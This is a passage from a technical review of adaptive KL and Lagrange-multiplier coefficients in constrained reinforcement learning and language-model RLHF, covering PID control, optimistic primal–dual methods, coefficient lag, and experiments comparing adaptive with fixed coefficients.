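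The violation is the average cost minus its limit, and the integral term is a running sum of violations that the method keeps from falling below zero. The proportional term drops as soon as the cost does, whereas the integral term stays high until the cost has been below its limit for a while. The integral term is still necessary, because without it λ would return to zero whenever the cost was exactly at its limit. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches its limit. Stooke and colleagues ignore falling costs in this term so that it never slows an improvement.

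In continuous time, the policy's weights under a plain multiplier behave like an oscillator damped by the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The proportional term adds damping in the direction that changes the cost, so it can help even when the KL penalty adds little curvature. In the linear KL model with K = 0.1 and p = 0.02, 67% of a deviation returns without the proportional term, and a proportional gain of 1 reduces this to about 20%.

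The plain method also oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym robot environments that Stooke and colleagues tried. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, adding a proportional term (K_P = 1) to the integral term (K_I = 0.01) damped the oscillations at all four cost limits while keeping the reward high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

These gains, like the step size in dual ascent, depend on the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. The learning curves were then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

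Recent research still treats the problem as one of delay. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control reduces oscillation but adds more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbance that policy changes cause and compensates for it directly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to set a different multiplier for each state. This makes the oscillation worse, so the method counters it with immediate feedback from an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty on the violation, (ρ/2) × violation². The gradient of this penalty is ρ × violation times the gradient of the cost, so the penalty acts like a proportional term with K_P = ρ.

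*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies proportional–integral control to language models. Its controller holds the policy's entropy near a target by changing the relative weights of successful and unsuccessful responses in the loss, with K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, as in the robot example. On mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 55.2% for GRPO without entropy control. When the training data came from an older policy, accuracy was 49.3% without control, 52.2% with the proportional term alone and 54.7% with both terms. The paper proves that the proportional term alone leaves a permanent error in that setting. It doesn't test integral control alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the proportional term damps oscillation in a language model.

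### Averaging

Many guarantees for primal–dual methods apply to an average over the run. In the bilinear example, Gidel and colleagues showed that the distance between the average of the alternating updates and the saddle point shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηt) after t updates. The average of the simultaneous updates diverges because the swings keep growing.

For constrained reinforcement learning, the average is usually a mixture policy, which picks one of the stored policies at random each time it is used. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that every intermediate policy has to stay in memory. Storing 1,000 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model would take 14 TB. They also note that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice. A mixture can therefore meet a harm limit by alternating between a harmful policy and one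 that refuses everything.

Averaging the parameters of a large model is easy, although *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls it impossible. But the result has no guarantee, because a network with averaged weights doesn't produce the average of the original output distributions. Instead of averaging, the paper keeps the coefficient fixed and applies it only when the average cost exceeds its limit. This removes the multiplier's dynamics, but the coefficient has to be large enough from the start, and the penalty's gradient switches on and off at the limit.

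Averaging the coefficient takes far fewer resources because it is a single number. One method that Lu and colleagues analyze averages the multipliers from the whole run, then trains a policy from the initial weights with the multipliers fixed at that average. A developer could approximate this by fixing the coefficient at its recent average and continuing to train until the policy settles, before deployment.

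### Nearly complete inner optimization

Another remedy is to train the policy almost to its optimum before each change in the multiplier. In the linear model this makes p close to 1, which removes most of the policy's delay. Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy then comes within ε of the best feasible reward and violates the constraints by at most ε, after about ε^(−2) policy-gradient evaluations. They add an entropy bonus, which, like the KL penalty, gives each multiplier a unique best policy.

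The theorem also requires the multiplier λ to decay slightly toward zero at each update, which adds damping but shifts the equilibrium. With a decay strength of μ, the cost settles μλ above its limit. At μ = 0.01 and λ = 0.54, the violation is about 0.005.

Lu and colleagues then shorten the inner loop. If training starts from a policy that is nearly optimal for the first multiplier, j policy steps per multiplier update give a rate of

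ε^(−(2 + 3/2^j))

The exponent is 3.5 with one inner step, 2.75 with two and 2.19 with four. Making ε ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as many evaluations with one inner step and 560 times with two, compared with 100 times for the full inner loop. The proof bounds how far the policy falls behind its moving optimum, a distance much like the tracking error in the scalar examples. To keep that distance small, the multiplier's step has to shrink as ε^2.5 with one inner step, but only as ε with the full loop.

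In a test with two actions, a plain primal–dual method oscillated for 1,000 updates, while the one-step method converged. The test was easy for the one-step method because, with a single state, its policy step reaches the exact optimum for the current multiplier. The main theorems cover finite sets of states and actions, and an extension covers policies that are log-linear in fixed features. For a language model, every inner loop would generate and score many new responses.

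### Optimistic primal–dual updates

Optimistic methods are designed to stabilize training without an inner loop by predicting the next step. In the bilinear example, Gidel and colleagues first take a trial step, then update from the original point using the gradient at the trial point. With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the saddle point shrinks by about 1% per update instead of growing by 1%. Another version needs less computation because it reuses the previous trial gradient to make the prediction.

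*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proved that the final policy of such a method converges at a geometric rate in constrained reinforcement learning. According to Lu and colleagues, the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. Li and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in their optimistic primal–dual method, OPD. It keeps an actual and a predicted version of the policy and the multiplier. Each iteration has four steps:

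1. Predict the next policy from the actual policy, using the previous predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier from the actual multiplier, using the cost of the previous predicted policy.
3. Update the actual policy from its old value, using the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier from its old value, using the cost of the new predicted policy.

In the version that works directly with probability distributions, each policy step maximizes the Lagrangian minus η times the KL divergence from the actual policy. The solution is proportional to

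[π̂^η π_ref^β exp(r − λC)]^(1/(η+β))

where π̂ is the actual policy. A larger η keeps the new policy closer to π̂.

The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability. Under suitable step sizes, the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the actual one, plus the squared error of the multiplier, is at most a constant times ρ^t after t iterations. For m constraints and rewards between −R and R, the published step sizes give

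ρ = max(3√m R / (3√m R + β), 50/63)

With one constraint and R = 1, the bound halves about every 42 iterations at β = 0.05 and every 210 at β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, ρ approaches 1 and the guarantee disappears. The theorem therefore still relies on the fixed KL penalty and doesn't cover an adaptive β.

The distribution version can't run on a language model, because normalizing the formula would require summing over all possible responses. The parameter version replaces each policy step with a natural-gradient step on the weights. Li and colleagues prove that its final policy and multiplier reach a neighborhood of the optimum, and that the size of this neighborhood depends on sampling and approximation errors. The bound multiplies each iteration's error term by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 122 at β = 0.05 in the example above.

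The proof also requires a saddle point among the policies the network can represent. Slater's condition doesn't guarantee one when the set of these policies isn't convex. For example, the earlier policy that used the same probability for both tokens satisfies Slater's condition but has no saddle point when β is close to zero.

Li and colleagues compared OPD with plain primal–dual updates on a two-action problem, using β = 0.05 and steps of 0.6, and only OPD converged. Simultaneous updates are stable near the optimum when c < β/V, where c is the multiplier step and V is the variance of the constraint. Here V is 0.21 at the optimum, so c must be below about 0.24. The plain method would have been stable near the optimum with a step of 0.2, or if it had updated the multiplier from the new policy.

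They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They chose large steps, including 0.5 for the multiplier, to make the plain method unstable. OPD ended up satisfying the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the plain method became less safe. OPD also had better average helpfulness and safety scores from learned models on test prompts.

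This experiment tested a simpler algorithm than the theorem covers. The policy used ordinary PPO-style updates, and only the multiplier was optimistic. Its logarithm moved in the direction

2g_t − g_(t−1)

where g_t is the current gradient. This equals g_t plus its latest change, and the changes add up to the current gradient over the run. The rule is therefore proportional–integral control of ln λ with equal gains on both terms, whereas Stooke and colleagues' example had a proportional gain 100 times the integral one.

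In the linear KL model, equal gains help most when the coefficient moves fast. At K = 0.5, the plain controller's swings never die out, but with equal gains the share of a deviation that returns falls to about 80%. At K = 0.1, equal gains lower that share only from 67% to 60%, while a proportional gain of 1 lowers it to about 20%. Li and colleagues did not compare OPD with a PID multiplier or a slower plain multiplier, so it is unclear whether optimism offers an advantage over either.

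## Where training practice departs from the theorems' assumptions

The convergence theorems state sufficient conditions, so a run that violates one may still converge, though that theorem no longer guarantees it. Sometimes a different theorem covers the run. The table lists the main departures from these conditions in documented language-model training and in RCPO's experiments.

| Premise | Departure in practice | What theory still covers | Likely consequence |
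|---|---|---|---|
| The critic learns fastest | Critic has half the policy's learning rate | Reversed-order and fixed-ratio theorems, for simpler critics | Mild when τ is near 1 |
| The coefficient learns slowest | Coefficient may respond faster than the policy | Nothing that includes a learned critic | Swings that fade unless something adds delay |
| Step sizes shrink in the right order | Constant rates, or a decaying policy rate with a constant controller gain | Constant-step bounds if the ratios stay constant | Policy can freeze away from the target |
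| Critic and policy have separate weights | One network for both | Nothing | Critic errors disturb the policy |
| The reward function is fixed | Reward whitening, retrained reward models | Constant-step bounds if the changes are slow | Small extra lag |
| The coefficient responds to the current cost | Moving averages | The usual theorems, if the average is fast | Growing swings if the window is long |
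| Training never ends | A few thousand batches | Constant-step bounds | Coefficient may not arrive in time |
| Each coefficient has one resting policy | Results depend on the random seed | Convergence to a set at best | Different β per seed, possible jumps |
| Noise averages to zero | Biased KL estimates, altered sampling | Convergence to a shifted target | Wrong resting point or, rarely, runaway β |

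### Learning rates and the order of speeds

Tessler and colleagues proved convergence for an algorithm in which the critic has the largest step size and the multiplier the smallest. In their experiments, however, the critic's learning rate was half the policy's. Dai and colleagues used a similar critic-to-policy ratio in Safe RLHF and set the multiplier's learning rate to more than 1,000 times the policy's.

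Current libraries differ in how they set the critic's learning rate relative to the policy's. *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a 2026 guide to the settings of the open training library verl, lists a default critic learning rate ten times the policy's. Hugging Face's current documentation for TRL's PPO trainer lists a single learning rate for both.

| Setting | Policy | Critic | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 in round one, then 0.04 |
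| RCPO, grid world | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| RCPO, simulated robots | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| verl defaults | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | Fixed β |
| TRL's current defaults | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Fixed β |

Safe RLHF's learning rates are in the complete reverse of the order the theorem assumes, but they aren't directly comparable because they have different units. The multiplier's rate converts excess cost into a change in ln λ, while a network's learning rate sets how far individual weights move.

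Adam, the usual optimizer, makes the comparison harder still. It divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, whether the loss is large or small. The theorems' step size multiplies the gradient itself, so it isn't the same as the configured learning rate.

Small changes to many weights also add up. Suppose a critic's output layer has 4,096 weights, each with an input of about 1. If every weight moves by 5 × 10⁻⁶ and their effects all push the prediction the same way, the prediction changes by about 0.02. In the earlier Safe RLHF example with α = 0.04, ln λ rises by 0.04 in one update. The two learning rates differ by a factor of 8,000, but the changes in ln λ and the prediction differ by a factor of about two, even before counting the critic's other layers.

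TRL multiplies the critic's loss by 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, this would make a separate critic learn ten times more slowly. It makes little difference under Adam, which divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, because the multiplier shrinks both by the same factor.

The policy can move at different speeds even under identical settings. When Hugging Face reproduced OpenAI's 2019 code, PyTorch's version of Adam moved the policy about six times as far in the first two epochs as TensorFlow's did, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The two versions place a small stabilizing constant differently. In one run with a larger model, the KL divergence from the reference policy spiked to 17.5 nats, against a target of 6.

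OpenRLHF, another training library, had a more drastic mix-up, according to its *Common CLI Options* reference. Earlier versions also applied the Muon optimizer's default learning rate of 0.02 to the parts of the network that Adam was training, which ruined the pretrained embeddings within about 100 steps.

### Measuring response rates

A better comparison uses response rates, the fraction of its remaining error that each learner closes per batch. A developer can measure the critic's rate q in three steps:

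1. Partway through a run, save the policy, the critic and the optimizer's state, and start two copies with the policy frozen.
2. Raise β by half in one copy and leave it alone in the other.
3. Train both critics, and after each batch compare their predictions on the same stored responses.

If β was 0.10 and 6 nats of divergence remain, the two predictions before the first token should end up 0.30 apart. If they are 0.15 apart after seven batches, q is about 0.09. Comparing two sets of predictions avoids the noise in observed returns. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 512 responses has a standard error of 0.04, which would obscure the last part of the recovery.

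The test should include a second, smaller step in β. Adam and value clipping both limit how far predictions move per batch, so a large gap may close at a constant speed rather than by a constant fraction per batch. If the halving time depends on the size of the step in β, a single q does not describe the critic.

To measure the policy's rate p, the developer repeats the test with the policy unfrozen and each copy's β held constant, then compares the copies' KL divergences from the reference policy. The rate p is the fraction of the remaining difference that appears per batch.

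The coefficient's rate follows from its formula if we assume that the policy adapts to each new β immediately. In the linear model of the KL controller, a 1% rise in β lowers the best policy's divergence by 2%, so a controller with gain K closes a fraction 2K of its error per batch. At the published gain of 0.1, that is 20%, ten times the rate of a policy with p = 0.02.

A similar calculation applies to Safe RLHF. Suppose costs for a given prompt have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with the reward. At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, each unit increase in λ lowers the best policy's cost by 5 points. With α = 0.04, the multiplier therefore closes 20% of its error per update. If p is 0.02, the multiplier is ten times faster than the policy, not 4,000 times.

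That is still the wrong order for a three-timescale theorem, and no convergence result with a learned critic covers it, but training can still work. In the linear model, the KL controller remains stable for any gain below 1/2. Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful responses from 53% to 2.5% over its three rounds. Its separate critics help because changes in λ don't cause them to lag.

A critic slower than the policy is a less serious departure. The reversed-order theorems cover this case if the multiplier is slowest, as in the nominal order of RCPO's experiments, but they assume a linear critic. The robot experiments also used τ = 0.95, so the policy relied on observed rewards as well as the slow critic.

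### Schedules that slow the policy but not the coefficient

The two-timescale theorem requires the slow step to shrink relative to the fast one. In OpenAI's 2019 code, the slow step grows relative to the fast one. According to Hugging Face, the policy's learning rate falls to zero over the run, while the controller's gain stays constant.

If the learning rate decays linearly to zero over 1,950 batches, the last 195 batches account for only 1% of the run's summed learning rate, so under Adam the policy can barely move during them. Over the same batches, β can change by a factor of almost 50.

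In the linear model, if p falls in proportion from 0.02 to 0.002, the share of a deviation that returns half a cycle later rises from 67% to 88%. At the lower value, half a cycle takes about 160 batches, so most of the remaining run passes before the controller's correction takes effect.

No theorem applies once the speed of the penalty coefficient β relative to the policy grows without limit. The damage is limited because a nearly frozen policy hardly responds to β. In practice, the policy may freeze away from the target, partway through an oscillation, and the last β may differ from the one that shaped the final policy. A developer can avoid both problems by lowering the controller's gain in proportion to the learning rate.

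Current libraries handle schedules in different ways:

- verl's *Config Explanation* (2026) lists a constant learning rate by default and an optional adaptive controller. With both, the speed ratios stay constant, so constant-step bounds are the relevant theory.
- OpenRLHF lowers the policy's and critic's rates along a cosine curve to 10% of their peak by default. If a developer also sets a KL target, the coefficient can become ten times faster relative to the policy, but no more.
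- Hugging Face's TRL uses linear decay, but its β is fixed, so the problem doesn't arise.
- The adaptive controllers from OpenDILab and PyTorch scale their updates by a fixed horizon, with no link to the learning rate.

Dai and colleagues used a cosine learning-rate schedule for the policy and critics in the first round and constant rates in the other two. They used one learning rate for the multiplier in each round. Tessler and colleagues shrank the multiplier's learning rate in the robot experiments "to avoid oscillations", but only by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹ per step. Even if the code applied this factor at each of the million samples, the rate would fall by only 0.1%.

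OpenRLHF and verl also let developers train the critic alone before updating the policy. This removes the critic's initial error in predicting the score, but it can't train a mixed critic to predict the KL penalty, because the policy still equals the reference policy. Every log ratio is therefore zero, and the critic's target doesn't depend on β. The warm-up does help with a safety cost, because the starting model already produces some harmful responses.

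### One network for the policy and the critic

The theorems treat the critic and the policy as separate variables with separate step sizes. In OpenAI's 2019 code, the critic is an extra output on the policy network. In RCPO's grid world, the two share three convolutional layers before splitting into separate layers. Each update makes one combined change to a shared weight, so different learning rates can separate only the parts that the critic and policy don't share.

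When the policy and critic share weights, coefficient lag can also affect the policy through the critic's training. In the earlier example, doubling β makes a mixed critic wrong by 0.9. Training the critic to correct this error changes the shared weights, which changes the policy's probabilities in ways unrelated to the reward. By comparison, returns with a standard deviation of 1, averaged over 1,024 responses, contribute noise of only about 0.03 to the same update. The lag can therefore bias the policy even at τ = 1, where a separate critic's lag would only add noise.

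This design adds the policy and critic gradients before Adam rescales them, so the weight on the critic's loss matters. A small weight limits the critic's effect on the policy but makes the critic slower to adjust to changes in β.

None of the convergence theorems covers a policy and critic that share weights. Training can still work in this case, as it did in the 2019 text-continuation runs. A developer can save memory without updates to one interfering with the other by freezing a single base model and training a separate small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each.

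### Reward whitening and other hidden changes

Even a constant β does not guarantee a constant objective for the critic. As Hugging Face describes it, the 2019 code rescales ("whitens") the token rewards in every minibatch:

r ← μ + (r − μ)/s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards in the minibatch. The scale 1/s acts as a hidden coefficient that multiplies both the score and the KL penalty.

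Suppose responses are 24 tokens long, penalties are negligible, and scores have a standard deviation of 1. When the average score is 0, s is about 0.20, and one extra point of score adds 4.9 to the whitened reward. When the average score has risen to 2, s is about 0.45, and one extra point adds only 2.2. The critic then has to relearn the value of a good response, even though neither β nor the reward model has changed.

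The faster the score rises, the larger the error in the critic's scale. If the two-point rise takes 100 batches, the scale shrinks by 0.8% per batch, and a critic with q = 0.1 uses a scale about 9% too large. If the same rise takes 1,950 batches, the error is only 0.4%. Small minibatches also add noise, since s fluctuates by about 2% with 1,024 responses and by about 18% with 16.

Adding μ back also shifts each token's reward, by −0.10 in the example with an average score of 2. This is harmless when every response has 24 tokens. If response lengths varied, it would penalize each extra token by about 0.05 points of score, and this length penalty would change as training progressed.

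TRL now leaves whitening off by default. Slow changes in the scale come from the policy's improving scores, so they are a form of policy drift, and constant-step bounds can accommodate them. Ziegler and colleagues normalize the scores once, which fixes the scale and causes no such drift. A running normalization of the score alone would be riskier, because it changes the balance between score and penalty. If the score's standard deviation doubled, the KL penalty would weigh twice as much relative to the original score.

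In experiments where they collected labels during training, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times after the start. Their summarization runs had about 3,900 batches, so the reward model changed every 195 batches on average, and more often early on. A critic with q = 0.1 halves the resulting error in seven batches, so it has time to recover between most changes.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues also add a supervised loss on ordinary instruction data, with a weight of 8 in the first round. The update divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ but not this loss, so the loss's weight relative to the reward is 8(1 + λ), or 16 at λ = 1 and 48 at λ = 5. Raising the safety multiplier λ also makes the policy imitate the instruction data more closely.

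Because λ changes these other weights too, its update no longer follows the slope of a dual function, as it does in ordinary dual ascent. It can still find the right multiplier if a higher λ always lowers the cost. Leaving the supervised loss aside, this is true of the best policy whenever

variance of cost + covariance of reward and cost > 0

The condition holds if harmful responses tend to score higher on helpfulness, which is the conflict that the multiplier is there to manage.

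### Moving averages and delay

Safe RLHF updates its multiplier using a moving average of the cost. An average over the last W batches reflects the policy as it was about (W − 1)/2 batches ago. In the linear KL model, the swings die out only if the total delay in batches is below roughly

1/(2K)

The total delay includes the one-batch delay from simultaneous updates. At a gain of K = 0.1, the total delay can be at most five batches, so averaging over nine batches puts the controller at its stability limit. With a 20-batch average, the gain has to stay below about 0.05.

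Safe RLHF's window is probably short enough. Each device generated 32 responses per batch, so if the published run script keeps a separate 128-response window on each device, the window covers four batches and adds a delay of 1.5 batches.

A moving average is a running estimate updated with a constant step. The multi-timescale theorems can include it as another variable if it adapts faster than the coefficient. If it doesn't, their guarantee no longer applies, and the linear model predicts serious problems. A KL controller often doesn't need the average because the measured KL is already steady enough, as the noise calculation below shows.

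### Runs of a few thousand batches

Ziegler and colleagues trained for only a few thousand batches. A finite run can't violate the Robbins–Monro conditions, because some continuation of its step sizes would always satisfy them. For the same reason, the conditions guarantee nothing about the finite run itself.

Following the theoretical step sizes would not help much. In the earlier example with three shrinking step sizes, each would still be less than five times the next smaller one after 1,950 updates. More than half of the coefficient's total step size would also fall in the first 50 updates, when the policy has barely started to learn.

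With constant step sizes, a developer has to separate the speeds of the critic, policy and coefficient while leaving the slowest enough time to converge. Suppose the critic removes 20% of its remaining error per batch, the policy 2% and the coefficient 0.2%. The coefficient then halves its error about every 350 batches, and a run of 1,950 batches leaves about 2% of its initial error. If each learner were instead 30 times slower than the one before it, the coefficient would need about 3,100 batches to halve its error, which is longer than the whole run. A tenfold separation is therefore close to the most that such a run can accommodate. Constant-step bounds describe the error that remains, which includes some noise, some lag and a little of the starting error.

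One of RCPO's reported results apparently comes from a run that hadn't converged. In the Ant task, Tessler and colleagues set a 25% limit on average torque and report a final average of 15.2%. A positive multiplier λ keeps falling while the torque is below the limit, so it can settle there only at zero. But training with λ = 0 from the start gave an average torque of 36.7%. Either λ was still falling when training stopped, or training at λ = 0 can settle on more than one policy.

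### Several resting policies for one coefficient

Three-timescale proofs assume that, for each fixed penalty coefficient, the policy converges to a single limit. Ziegler and colleagues adopted their controller because runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds reached different KL divergences. This may mean that the assumption fails, although some of those runs may not have finished converging.

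To tell these explanations apart, a developer could raise β by 50%, wait for the KL divergence to settle, then restore β and wait again. If the divergence doesn't return to its old value, the policy has probably moved to a different resting point. The divergence would not return for the earlier two-token policy, which jumps between mostly risky and mostly safe tokens.

Without uniqueness, the coefficient is no longer guaranteed to converge. If the policy changes smoothly with β near each resting point, every run can still reach the target divergence, though runs may end with different values of β and policies that differ in other ways. The coefficient can cycle endlessly only if the policy's divergence jumps across the target whenever β passes a threshold.

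### Noisy and biased measurements

Random noise in the measured KL divergence is a minor problem. In the model with normally distributed rewards, when the KL divergence is at its target of 6 nats, the log ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of 3.5 nats. The average over 1,024 responses has a standard error of 0.11 nats, or 1.8% of the target. At K = 0.1 and p = 0.02, this noise makes β fluctuate by only about 1%.

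Bias matters more, because it changes where the controller settles. verl offers several ways to estimate the KL divergence from samples, including k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2 and k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ for a token with log ratio ℓ. Over the policy's own samples, k1 and k3 average to the true divergence, but k2 doesn't. If a true divergence of 6 nats is spread evenly over 24 tokens with normally distributed log ratios, k2 averages 6.75. The theorems still apply to a controller that uses k2, but with a target of 6 it would settle at a true divergence of about 5.4.

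All of these estimators assume that the responses come from the policy whose probabilities the code uses. Sampling settings can break this assumption. In an informal test described in Hugging Face's guide, the code did not adjust the log-probabilities for the sampling temperature, and the KL divergence rose faster than expected while performance got worse.

Dai and colleagues generated responses at a temperature of 1.2 with a penalty on repeated tokens. Their multiplier therefore enforced the cost limit for that sampling distribution, and the average cost could differ under the settings used in deployment.

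A mismatch of this kind can make a KL controller fail outright. The average log ratio is guaranteed to be nonnegative only over the policy's own samples. With altered sampling, it can be negative even when the policy has moved far from the reference policy. The controller would then lower β by 2% in every batch, weakening the penalty when it should be stronger. To prevent this, the training code has to compute log-probabilities with the same temperature and token penalties it used for sampling.

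## Experiments comparing adaptive and fixed coefficients

Published experiments usually compare the final scores of runs with adaptive and fixed coefficients. Few vary how fast the coefficient changes or measure the critic's error, so they are better evidence on whether adaptation improves scores than on coefficient lag. Adaptive coefficients scored higher in some comparisons and lower in others, and the largest study found neither type consistently better.

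### Robot tasks with ten seeds

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each with a limit on average cost. They first trained policies with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ between 0.1 and 10, to find the one that should meet a given limit. They then compared this fixed value with dual ascent and a proportional–integral controller, using two limits per task and ten random seeds. The table counts the outcomes over the 16 combinations of task and limit.

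| Multiplier | Average cost met the limit | Highest return among methods that met the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Dual ascent | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| Proportional–integral | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining combination, no method met the limit. Many differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, and some methods missed a limit by only about 2%. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on both the task and the limit.

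With a fixed multiplier, the cost often ended far below the limit. On a hopping task with a limit of 25, the average cost was 6, and the return was lower than with either adaptive rule. Fixed runs also varied widely between seeds when the limit was loose. On the four velocity tasks with a limit of 400, the standard deviation of the final cost ranged from 199 to 428 with a fixed λ and from 35 to 191 with dual ascent. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem with a fixed β. An adaptive coefficient can correct each run separately.

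The study tried one setting per adaptive rule, but these settings imply very different speeds. By the published formulas, a cost 10 above the limit raises λ by 0.35 per update under dual ascent, while the integral term of the other controller adds only 0.001. That controller's proportional gain is no larger than its integral gain, so the proportional term adds little damping and the controller is in effect a slow plain multiplier. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, it ended at a cost of 27. At that excess, λ would rise by only about 3 over the run's 1,750 updates, so the run may have ended too early.

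### A fixed penalty for language-model safety

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports the closest comparison for language models. It compares Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier against a fixed λ of 20, with two different cost models. Human evaluators judged responses to the paper's own test prompts and to JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts that ask for harmful content.

| Cost model | Test prompts | Safe responses, adaptive λ | Safe responses, fixed λ |
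|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Paper's own | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Safe RLHF's | JailbreakBench | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| New | Paper's own | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| New | JailbreakBench | 71.0% | 91.5% |

The fixed penalty did better in all four comparisons, and the share of responses that were both safe and helpful also rose. But adaptivity isn't the only difference between the two objectives. The fixed version applies its penalty only above the limit, doesn't divide the update by 1 + λ, and keeps the whole KL penalty in the reward. Its weight on the cost was probably also much larger, since Safe RLHF's published run script caps λ at 5.

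A further test suggests that the coefficient's size matters a great deal. Many responses to jailbreak prompts were still unsafe when λ varied between 3 and 10. Fixing λ at 30 made all of them safe according to the cost model, but many responses became less helpful. To isolate the effect of adaptivity, a test would need to compare the adaptive λ with a fixed λ close to its average.

The paper attributes the instability of Safe RLHF to its changing multiplier and gives a guarantee for the fixed penalty. If average rewards can differ by at most W, the best policy exceeds the cost limit by at most W/λ, because the penalty for a larger violation would outweigh any possible gain in reward. With W = 10 and λ = 20, this allows a violation of 0.5, half the range of the new cost model's scores. The guarantee is too weak to explain the good results. The comparison also covers only final responses, so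 it doesn't show whether the adaptive multiplier oscillated or the critics lagged.

### Oscillation in a small language model

In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write prompts that make another model produce toxic text. A multiplier λ limited how much of GPT-2's output was gibberish. They found that plain dual ascent depended heavily on λ's learning rate, and that a poor choice made λ oscillate severely and destabilized training. This is direct evidence that the coefficient's speed matters in a language model, but it comes from learning curves with three seeds, and they don't give the learning rate at which these problems begin.

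Their remedy updates λ to minimize

−y ln λ − (1 − y) ln(1 − λ)

where y is 1 if the latest batch violates the limit and 0 otherwise. This made λ steadier and reduced the amount of gibberish. However, the average of this loss is smallest when λ equals the share of batches that violate the limit. If the task requires λ = 0.5, about half the batches must therefore violate the limit to keep λ there, and λ can never exceed 1. Dual ascent has neither restriction, because it keeps raising λ for as long as the violation lasts.

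The same study compares a method that uses an adaptive multiplier with one that gives the gibberish penalty a fixed weight of 1. The adaptive method struck a better balance between toxicity and readable text, but it also had a different bonus for novel prompts. Zheng and colleagues did not measure the critic's error in either comparison.

λ can also change suddenly when it is optimized too well, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ for a fixed policy. Its exact minimum is at zero when the cost is below the limit and at the highest allowed λ when the cost is above it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) avoid these jumps with a different objective for λ in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method met the average cost limit in all six settings tested, and they also measured how much λ changed during training.

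### Adaptive β without a critic

Coefficient lag can't occur in direct preference optimization (DPO), because it trains the policy directly on preference pairs and has no critic. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(βM)

where M is the log ratio of the preferred response to the reference policy, minus the log ratio of the rejected one.

In *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, Chai (2026) adjusts β at two speeds. A fast loop multiplies β by 1 + 4H, where H is the entropy of the current batch, so β rises immediately when the model is uncertain. A slow loop changes the base value of β according to a moving average of the KL divergence. If that average is twice the target, the base value rises by 1% per step.

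Chai used DualLoop-DPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 300 preference pairs for 120 steps, using one seed. Two other language models judged responses to 200 prompts and preferred DualLoop-DPO to a fixed β in 86.3% of comparisons. The win rate was 80% without the fast loop and 78% without the moving average.

These win rates are hard to reconcile with Chai's other results. In an earlier test on 50 prompts, the best fixed β beat the untrained model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other. DualLoop-DPO beat the untrained model 87% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two methods with such similar results should each win about half of their direct comparisons. The different prompts and the judges' preferences may explain some of the discrepancy. Against the method in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization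 (2025)*, which gives each preference pair its own β, DualLoop-DPO won 91% of comparisons according to one judge but only 64% according to the other.

The fixed baseline may also have been too weak. Chai tried β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the largest value did best, so a larger one might have done better. DualLoop-DPO starts from 0.1, but if H ranges from 0 to 1, its fast loop can raise β to 0.5. Its advantage could therefore come from a higher average β rather than from the feedback.

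It is also unclear whether the slow loop adjusts β in the right direction. Once DPO has converged, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. If labelers prefer one response 73% of the time, the loss is smallest at M = 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 5 nats at β = 0.2. Early in training, however, M is near zero and the gradient is proportional to β, so a larger β can move the policy away from the reference faster. Chai makes the same point about high β. In a run of only 120 steps, raising β when the KL divergence is too high could therefore increase the divergence further, although an optimizer such as Adam would weaken this effect by rescaling the gradients. Chai reports no curves of β or the KL divergence that could show whether this happened.

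Two other studies of language models changed a coefficient during training:

- *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) compares an adaptive entropy coefficient with a constant one. Test scores were similar, but with the constant coefficient, entropy grew out of control midway through training and responses became long and repetitive. The adaptive coefficient prevented this.
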